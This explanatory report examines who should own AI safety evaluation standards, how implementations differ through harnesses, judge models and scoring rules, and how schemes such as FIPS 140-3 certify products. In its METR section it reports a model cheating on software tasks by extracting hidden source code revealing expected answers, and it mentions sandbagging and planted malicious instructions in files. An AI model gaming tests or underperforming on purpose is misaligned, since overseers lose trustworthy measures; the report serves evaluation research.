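# Who should own and maintain shared standards for AI safety evaluations, and how implementations are certified

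## What an evaluation standard consists of, and what can be owned

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something dangerous, or can help a person do so, under stated conditions. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments and business customers want to rely on them too. Many evaluations begin as one team's project, with its own questions and scoring method. A shared standard would let two organisations test two models and compare the scores. Its ownership matters because whoever owns it would have the power to decide what counts as a pass.

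Interest in outside testing has grown in 2026. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, describes industry calls, state laws, federal bills and executive action meant to have someone other than the developer assess AI systems. Different proposals call for independent audits, a market of private verifiers, a single testing body, a government office that approves releases, or outside staff inside the companies. Under any of them, someone has to write the test and keep it up to date.

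### One test, taken apart

Suppose Larch, an invented chatbot developer, creates a test called HelpCheck to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful help. Its staff list ten kinds of request that a chatbot should refuse, such as instructions for making a poison or for tracking a former partner's phone. From this hazard list they write 2,000 prompts. They publish half so that others can practise, and keep the other 1,000 secret as held-out test items so that developers cannot train a model on them. A harness, the software that runs the model during a test, feeds each prompt to the chatbot and fixes conditions such as its instructions, memory, access to web search and time limit. A judge model, a second AI model, then marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The scoring rule divides the number of harmful answers by the total number of answers, and the pass mark is a rate below 1%.

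HelpCheck's specification is its written rules for what the test covers, the conditions for running it, how to score it and what to report. An implementation is the prompts, harness code, judge model and working procedures someone uses to carry out those rules, and it may be open or proprietary. If Larch publishes its own implementation as an example for others to compare theirs with, that is a reference implementation. A result, such as a laboratory's report of 8 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts (0.8%), applies only to one version of the chatbot, tested with one implementation on one occasion.

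It is hard to decide how much the specification should settle. Suppose it names no judge model and requires only one that agrees with human raters on 95% of answers. The judge could then mark 50 answers in 1,000 wrongly, while the pass mark allows fewer than 10 harmful answers. Two laboratories could both follow the specification and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot, and implementations of real evaluations do disagree. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish the standards on testing and certification, describe the trade-off in a draft, *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025). General rules suit many uses but can produce significant differences between assessments. Very detailed rules give consistent assurance but narrow the scope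 or slow improvement.

A specification can also contain several kinds of rules, which different organizations can write. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Guidance for drafting normative documents* (2026) separates requirements for the thing being tested, methods for an activity such as testing, and rules for the whole assessment scheme. In HelpCheck, the pass mark is a requirement, and the harness conditions and scoring rule are part of the method. The scheme rules cover who may run the test and how often a developer must repeat it. A regulator could set the pass mark and leave the method to engineers at another organization.

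### What can be owned or controlled separately

Copyright in a standard's text lets its holder control the copying and adapting of the wording, but not the method it describes, so a rival may write its own test based on the same idea. ISO keeps the copyright in its standards and sells them. A copy of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for accreditation bodies accrediting conformity assessment bodies* (2017) costs 159 Swiss francs.

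Patents can cover techniques, such as a procedure for generating prompts that get round a chatbot's refusals, and they may belong to someone who did not help write the standard. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) carries a copyright notice and a separate notice that some of its content may be covered by patents, which ISO takes no responsibility for identifying.

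The name is a third piece of property, which can be protected as an ordinary trademark or as a certification mark. An ordinary trademark identifies the company a product comes from. A certification mark is a name or logo that others may use only for products or results that meet its owner's rules. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance, *Certification mark applications*, gives the example of the ENERGY STAR label, which the Environmental Protection Agency owns and other companies put on their appliances. Before registering a certification mark, the owner must file a copy of its standards and declare that it does not make or market the goods or services that carry the mark. Larch therefore could not register HelpCheck in the United States as a certification mark for chatbots and then put it on its own chatbots. It could register the name as an ordinary trademark and license it, or transfer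 it to an organisation that sells no chatbots.

Larch controls the held-out test items mostly because it has the file. Anyone who needs to see the file signs a contract first.

The right to approve changes comes from a charter, a contract, or simply holding the password to the site that hosts the text. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) distinguishes a "member" of a scheme, which takes part in developing, revising or approving its rules, from a "participant", which works under the rules but has no such role. A steward is the organisation that maintains a specification or tool and decides on changes, whether or not it owns every right in it. In a multi-party standards body, several independent parties share formal control. If Larch sets up a foundation to maintain HelpCheck and appoints the whole board, the foundation is a steward, but Larch still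 has control.

Larch could publish the HelpCheck specification under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, and still decide who gets a recognised score by keeping either the name or the hidden prompts. If it keeps the name, a critic who thinks the hazard list is too short can publish a longer one but must call it something else, and customers whose contracts require a HelpCheck score will have no use for it. If Larch gives away the name as well and keeps only the 1,000 hidden prompts, others can write new prompts from the hazard list, but their scores will not be comparable with earlier ones, so anyone who wants a comparable score has to send a model to Larch. Larch could also train its own chatbot on the hidden prompts, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

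Protecting a standard's name and keeping its test prompts secret both have legitimate uses. Without a protected name, a developer could drop the hardest hazards and still advertise a pass, and without secret prompts the test would soon measure memorization. An outsider needs to know whether the party that holds these controls also has a product that must pass the test.

### From a conformance test to accreditation

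Someone who reads a HelpCheck score in an advertisement is trusting the software, the people who ran it and whoever declared the result a pass. Conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, checks each of the three separately.

The first step is a conformance test, which checks whether the software follows the specification, without judging any real AI model. For HelpCheck, the tester could connect a dummy chatbot whose canned replies are harmful for exactly 20 of the 1,000 prompts. A correct implementation should report 2%. If it reports 1.4%, the judge model or the counting is at fault.

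The evaluator is the organisation that runs the test on an AI system. ISO/IEC 17025, the 2017 standard for laboratories, sets requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation. A laboratory must keep commercial and financial pressure from compromising its work. It must continually look for risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, shared resources or contracts, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them. Other clauses cover method validation, technical records, measurement uncertainty and the reporting of results.

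If HelpCheck's 1,000 prompts are a random sample of the requests that the hazard list covers, 8 harmful answers are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 1.6% (a 95% interval). In the laboratory standard, a "decision rule" sets how to account for this uncertainty when stating that something conforms. The chatbot passes under a rule that uses only the measured 0.8%. It fails if the rule requires the top of the interval to be below 1%, which would allow at most three harmful answers. So whoever writes the decision rule can change how many harmful answers are allowed, even if the stated pass mark stays the same.

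A laboratory's report covers only what the laboratory tested. In certification, a third party reviews the evidence, decides whether the requirements have been met and, if so, formally states that they have. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user of the product. When Larch makes this statement about its own chatbot, the ISO/IEC term is a declaration. Work by an outside consultant still counts as Larch's own if the consultant acts for Larch and under its control. An auditor checks whether claims, controls or tests meet stated criteria, and may supply part of the evidence without running any prompts.

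ISO/IEC 17065 sets the requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Its revision is nearly finished, and DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the final draft, is open for comment until 28 October 2026. According to its abstract, the draft covers competence, consistent operation and impartiality, much like the standard for laboratories, but certification bodies do different work. The 2012 edition has clauses on reviewing the evidence, deciding whether to certify, monitoring the product afterwards, handling changes to it, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate. For a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, the clauses that apply after certification may matter more than those on the initial decision.

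Accreditation gives people a reason to trust a laboratory or certifier. It is a recognised body's formal statement that the laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for particular activities. ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of accreditation bodies themselves. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, a page from a US accreditation body, lists testing, inspection and several sorts of certification among the activities the standard covers. An accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme. An international association at the top of this system runs an arrangement for mutual recognition among accreditation bodies. It took over the work of two older associations on 1 January 2026, as it announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation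 organisations* (2026), and has been known since April as Global ACI (2026).

A test can be poor even if every link in this chain is sound. If Larch's hazard list leaves out the harm that people actually suffer, accredited laboratories will consistently measure the wrong thing. CDT's article gives the real example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers did.

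The scheme owner coordinates these steps by setting the rules for certifying against a specification. It need not own the specification, so an insurers' association could run a certification scheme based on Larch's text. Under the draft ISO/IEC guidelines, the scheme owner should be a legal entity, have enough money to do the job and cover its liabilities, and give businesses access on equal terms. It should control certificates and marks through enforceable agreements and say who deals with fraudulent use. It can also repeat or re-examine certifiers' work, and may keep the details of those checks to itself so that certifiers stay careful.

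The word "certified" can refer to quite different objects, and press releases do not always make clear which.

| Object | What the statement would mean for HelpCheck | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This version of the chatbot met the pass mark under the stated conditions | Later versions and other settings |
| Organisation | The developer has procedures for testing each release and acting on failures | Whether any particular chatbot passes |
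| Evaluator | The laboratory is competent and impartial for this test (in ISO/IEC terms, accreditation) | Whether the test covers the right hazards |
| Evaluation software | The harness, judge model and scoring follow the specification | Whether someone ran it properly on a real model |

ISO/IEC 17065 fits the first row, and ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs bodies that certify management systems, fits the second. Certification of the software itself is rare in AI but has long worked for cryptographic modules.

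### Who might own a standard

A developer knows best how its models fail and can revise a test within days, but it has a conflict of interest because its own products have to pass. A nonprofit with nothing to sell avoids that conflict. It still has to find the steady income and liability insurance that a scheme owner needs, and its most likely donors are often the companies whose models it would test.

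An industry consortium can fund the work through membership fees and count on its members to use the result. But those members share an interest in a test they can all pass. A CDT paper warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

Formal standards bodies offer settled procedures, national votes and acceptance across borders, but they are slow. The scheme guidelines quoted above will replace a 2013 edition; the draft is dated June 2025, and a year later ISO/IEC still listed the revision as awaiting approval. Formal bodies also risk producing a single text to cover every use. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues for flexible processes with many kinds of participant and for standards that differ by industry, which counts against any single owner of a universal rule set.

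A government can give a test legal force and answers to voters for it, but public ownership alone does not give a test that force. In the working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. Almost every evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its findings, and only the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

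### Questions for each case

Existing arrangements run from a government scheme for cryptographic software to evaluators that AI laboratories pick for themselves, and they divide these rights and duties very differently. The same questions apply to all of them:

- Who owns the text, and on what terms may others copy or adapt it?
- Who owns the name, and who may put it on a product or a result?
- Who holds the hidden test items, if there are any, and does that holder also build models?
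- Who can change any of these, and who can block a change?
- Who pays for upkeep, and who pays for each test?
- Who certifies, what does the certificate cover, and who has checked the certifier?
- What happens after a failure, whether a model fails the test, the test turns out to be flawed, or a certified product does harm?

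## Why the same evaluation can give different results

A certificate for evaluation software means little if another implementation of the same specification would have given the opposite verdict. Published results show how much implementations can differ and, in several cases, which part of the specification causes the gap. The two largest recent gaps come from tests that measure model capabilities rather than safety, but tests for dangerous capabilities use the same kinds of software and scoring, so they have the same measurement problems.

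### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction to shorten long conversations while keeping the information the task needs.

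| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both setups use maximum effort. The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A specification that fixed the reasoning effort but left memory open would therefore leave most of the difference in place.

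OpenAI had already explained how this happens for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

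Both harnesses are valid: ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It will publish both scores with labels, but the labels are easily lost. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the mismatched comparison.

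In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring. Suppose Larch also had to show that its chatbot could not carry out a long cyberattack. A harness that discarded the chatbot's reasoning after each step would lower its score and make it look safer than it is when customers use it. If the specification let Larch choose the harness, Larch could pass without changing the chatbot.

### The scoring rule

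METR (2026), a US nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

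METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

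All three figures use the same runs, so the gap comes entirely from the scoring rule. A specification could settle that rule in a sentence. Specifying how thoroughly to look for cheating would be harder, and two laboratories that both count cheating as failure will still get different results if one of them reads more transcripts. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the harness can change this score too. The same problem arose with another model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that human review cut METR's estimate for that model from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

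### What the joint government tests found

Governments have studied some of these effects together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are AI institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In an earlier exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. They aimed to develop a better shared method, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

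The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. The Network released results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

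Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, giving two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Other institutes translated the tasks and marked the answers in their languages, and two judge models also marked them. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. A rate of 5% was already enough to make HelpCheck's judge too inaccurate for HelpCheck's pass mark.

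Some of the judges' mistakes were obvious, such as treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others came from the rules, as when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The judges were usually more lenient than people, and both were stricter in Mandarin. Human markers also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

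A pass did not always mean that the agent had behaved safely, either. Canada's team found that the models often did better in Farsi than in English when someone had planted a malicious instruction in a file or web page. The team suspected that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In the hacking strand, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two benchmarks. They all started with the same tools, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Each institute then varied some of these settings.

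- Higher temperatures hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F. On one benchmark, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The likely reason is that two other sampling settings, which limit the choice of words, differed between the models.
- Changing the prompt, or taking away one tool, had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. The agents usually found a way round the missing tool.
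- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

The last finding may not hold for stronger models. In a separate UK AISI test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A specification with a fixed token limit could therefore measure one year's models fairly but understate what the next year's can do.

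The hacking tests also contained faults. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts of failed attempts for signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or broken connections, and found them in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger agent could have worked around most of these faults, but they probably made both models look less capable than they were.

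### Telling a faulty implementation from chance

Two perfectly matched laboratories will still report slightly different scores. Suppose each runs HelpCheck on the same chatbot with 1,000 prompts drawn at random from one large pool. The first finds 20 harmful answers (2.0%) and the second finds 31 (3.1%). The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is

√[(0.020 × 0.980 + 0.031 × 0.969) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0070, or 0.7 percentage points.

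The gap of 1.1 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Identical implementations would produce a gap at least that large roughly 12% of the time, so it is weak evidence that either laboratory made a mistake. With 12,000 prompts each and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points and the gap is about 5.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons. If both laboratories tested the same chatbot, the difference must then come from their implementations.

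The two laboratories could learn more from fewer prompts by using the same ones. Suppose both run an identical set of 1,000, and the 20 prompts that produce harmful answers at the first laboratory are all among the 31 that do so at the second. They disagree on 11 prompts, and the second laboratory gets the harmful answer each time. If the implementations were equivalent, each disagreement would be equally likely to have the harmful answer at either laboratory, and the chance of all 11 being at the same one would be about 1 in 1,000. The laboratories can also read the answers to those 11 prompts and find out why they disagree. But when the prompts are secret, as some in the AILuminate benchmark are, their owner has to trust a second laboratory with them.

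In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser gives several laboratories the same item to test, collects their results and investigates any that fall outside an agreed tolerance. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, expects laboratories to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist. For AI, the shared item could be a reference model, which is an openly available model that every laboratory stores and runs unchanged. Unlike a dummy chatbot with canned replies, which is a kind of known-answer test, a reference model also uses the harness's memory and tools. If the laboratories' results for the reference model differ by more than chance would explain, their implementations differ. If those results agree but the results for Larch's chatbot don't, the laboratories should check whether Larch served them the same version.

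Judge models make agreement between laboratories harder to interpret. If every laboratory uses the same judge, they will agree even when its scores are wrong, and their scores may all shift when the judge's developer updates it. Using different judges exposes disagreements, but laboratories then need human markers to find out which judge is right. NAAIMES's first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to check judges against human ratings on a representative sample. A judge that does well on the reference model's answers may still mis-score answers from a newer model or in another language.

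The model under test may also change without the evaluator knowing. NAAIMES warns that different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact code and every setting. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. That would catch a badly configured model, but evaluators who look for errors only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to end up near the developer's scores.

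A frozen reference model avoids unannounced changes, but it becomes outdated. A model that never learned to use compaction might get the same score in both of ARC Prize's harnesses, so testing the harnesses with it would not reveal the difference that mattered for GPT-6 Astra.

### What evaluators agree on, and what they should disclose

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss common principles. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), called the outcome a preliminary consensus. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

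- decide what they are testing for before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the conditions to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
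- consider different languages and cultures.

None of the eight sets a limit on how far two laboratories' results may differ. The members also left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to prioritise on a limited budget, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that some institutes have since proposed. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. That is sensible, but it will make the most dangerous capabilities the hardest for outsiders to retest.

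NAAIMES's best-practice document is stricter about scoring than about harnesses. It says that evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. How far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. By that advice, evaluators should not compare an 11.3-hour horizon that counts cheating as failure with another model's horizon that counts it as success. Both of ARC Prize's harnesses, however, have a proper use. The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models are inclined to behave, as well as most of the problems specific to testing agents. It would not cover HelpCheck, which tests refusals.

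OpenAI goes into more detail about reporting in its playbook for third-party evaluators. It asks each report to say which kind of claim the test supports: what a model can do at its strongest, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. The report should then give:

- enough detail about the tasks to show which skills or failures they test
- the system tested, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
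- the budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks on validity, and how any problems changed the score.

The validity checks cover cheating, refusals that hide an ability, test questions that were in the training data, broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call it a lower bound. These disclosures would have made the ARC-AGI-3 and METR gaps easy to understand. But OpenAI makes the disclosures subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and it does not try to settle how to test for misaligned behaviour.

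OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how evaluations are run. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, and suggests the open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Testing a model in the software its customers use is reasonable, but if Codex became the reference implementation for everyone, OpenAI would control the test conditions for both its own models and its rivals'.

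### Keeping a test in repair

A misnamed file is easy to correct once someone finds it, but someone has to look for it, publish a new version and tell users which old scores are no longer comparable. NAAIMES recommends version numbers that distinguish significant design changes from bug fixes. When METR expanded the tasks in its time-horizon test and moved to new software, it reported the change and reran models with the new setup, which OpenAI presents as a good example.

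Errors can remain in a popular benchmark for a long time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI helped to select in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which could lower a flawless programmer's score by up to 16 points. Frontier models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A test for dangerous skills that rejected correct solutions would make models look safer than they are.

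FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, needed even more correction. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version of this tier, so that score is not directly comparable with scores on the original.

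FrontierMath also shows how ownership can damage trust in a test that may be sound. OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, but the public learned of the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. Critics asked whether OpenAI could have trained on the questions. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check results independently. Epoch also acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on a private promise from the company whose score was in question.

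A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, proposes that AI companies hand their private evaluations to third-party runners, which would test many companies' models and publish the results while keeping the questions secret. This would let outsiders compare models on tests that only one company can run today. Each company would still know the questions in the tests it wrote, so its own models would need to be scored on a separate set of questions that it had never seen.

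## How cryptographic modules and content credentials are certified

Outside testers have evaluated competing cryptographic products for three decades. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, makes digital signatures or stores keys. It may be a free software library or a sealed device whose code only its maker can read. Until 1995, each government office had to assess such products itself, with no common requirements. That July, NIST and its Canadian counterpart, now the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, announced a joint programme to validate (the programme's term for certify) each module once for everyone. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) describes how the programme runs. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information, and Canada recommends the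 same to its departments.

A much younger scheme, C2PA, covers the cameras and software that record where a photo or video came from. Both schemes certify competing and often proprietary implementations of a published specification, so they are a useful comparison for AI evaluations.

### Who controls the cryptographic standard

The current US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, adopts two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 sets security requirements in 11 areas, at four increasingly strict levels. ISO/IEC 24759 quotes each requirement, lists the evidence the vendor must supply, and explains how the tester should check it. A joint ISO/IEC committee maintains both standards.

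The two governments kept the power to overrule that committee. They may add, change or delete tests, and they may replace whole annexes of ISO/IEC 19790, including its list of approved algorithms. NIST publishes these changes itself after inviting comments on a draft, so it can ban a weak cipher without waiting for an international vote. For an AI evaluation such as HelpCheck, an international body could likewise maintain the harness conditions and scoring rule while each regulator keeps its own hazard list.

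NIST also owns the FIPS 140-3 logo, which is a certification mark. It sells no cryptographic modules, so none of its own products need to pass validation.

### From known answers to a certificate

The algorithms are the easiest part to check because a standard cipher must produce the same output whenever it is given the same key, message and settings. In a known-answer test, the tester feeds inputs to the module and compares its outputs with the correct ones, and a single wrong bit is a failure. The tester can generate fresh inputs and work out the right answers, so the test does not depend on a fixed set of secret questions, and a program that gets every answer right must be doing the calculation.

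A module can run a cipher correctly and still leak the key, so the vendor hires a laboratory to test the whole module against the wider requirements. The laboratory needs accreditation from NVLAP, a US programme that NIST also runs. After testing, the laboratory sends the government reviewers its report and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. The reviewers make a quick first check, then examine the documents and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do more testing. After a final review, NIST assigns a certificate number and adds the module to a public list.

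The vendor pays for all of this. NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a full submission in 2026, depending on the security level, up from $8,000 to $10,000 in 2020. Laboratories set their own fees, as NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total, including consultants, can easily exceed $200,000. A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to be lenient. The programme counters this by having government staff review the reports and by making accreditation revocable. In 2024 it added "quality errors" to the points that count against a laboratory.

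NIST (2011) reported that 61% of the cryptographic modules submitted for testing had security flaws that vendors corrected during the process. The figure is old and comes from the testing programme itself, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes before anyone issues a certificate.

Each certificate has a narrow scope. One that NIST issued in November 2026 covers the cryptographic library of the Go programming language. It is valid for five years, certifies the library at the lowest of four levels, and applies only when the library runs in its approved mode. It gives no assurance about the strength of keys from outside the library. It links to the separate validation of each algorithm, so a buyer can trace which checks the laboratory and NIST made.

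### The queue

On 30 November 2026, 181 modules had a laboratory's report but were still awaiting a certificate, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Another 226 were being tested at laboratories, according to NIST's *IUT List*. The number awaiting a certificate had been 236 in September 2025, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 244 on 24 July. Of the 172 modules named in NIST's November list, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Nine had reached that stage since 28 October, and the other four had been there since 2025. ABI Research's undated figure of nearly two years before review begins therefore looks out of date.

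The whole process still takes much longer than the wait for a reviewer. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a free library that much of the internet relies on, was released in April 2025. Its laboratory had finished testing by 9 October, according to the press release *Lightship Security and the OpenSSL Corporation Submit OpenSSL 3.5.4 for FIPS 140-3* (HackerNoon, 2025). Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the certificate followed in November 2026. The government's part took about 13 months, and the time from release to certificate was about 19 months. Another vendor, SafeLogic, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). At the end of November, the reviewers and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it.

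The reviewers have shortened the queue partly by checking some modules less closely. In 2024 they issued interim certificates that lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, described the queue as much improved afterwards. But Lawlor (2025), who heads the laboratory that tested OpenSSL, told a conference that these measures had not significantly reduced waiting times. He estimated that the programme had about 15 reviewers, and reported a new plan to review some modules, such as the simplest software, more narrowly. NIST is also working with laboratories and vendors to automate more of the process (atsec, *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*).

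The delays matter most when the algorithms have to change. OpenSSL 3.5 introduced algorithms designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and browsers already use such algorithms. In December 2026, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 certificate records covered either of the two main new algorithms.

### Changes, flaws and old code

A FIPS certificate applies to an exact version of a module in the environments where the laboratory tested it. A vendor that uses OpenSSL's module unchanged can get a certificate in its own name without repeating the tests, but changed code needs a new submission. In 2026 NIST charges $5,500 to review an ordinary update and $2,500 for a fix to a publicly listed vulnerability. Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, NIST waived the fee for such fixes to encourage vendors to make them, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate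 Maintenance* (2020). Under that standard, a module counted as new if more than 30% of its security-relevant parts had changed.

Critics have long complained that these rules keep old code in use. Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) noted that FIPS 140 had historically lacked a dedicated process for handling vulnerabilities, unlike two other major security schemes. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a 2026 post by Hurst, reports that 324 of 415 validated modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. Some of the 324 may have needed no fix, but a buyer cannot tell which from the public record. Peter Hesse, a reader of the post, blamed the cost and delay of revalidation, which make it cheaper to leave a bug alone. He suggested that NIST publish how stale each certificate is, because a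 module patched eleven times currently looks the same on its lists as one that has never been changed.

NIST replies that the programme has neither the information nor the authority to decide for an agency whether to install a fix before validation. It recommends fixing a known risk quickly and then putting the new version through expedited validation. This is sensible security advice, but until that validation is complete, the agency has to choose between certified code with a known flaw and fixed code without a certificate.

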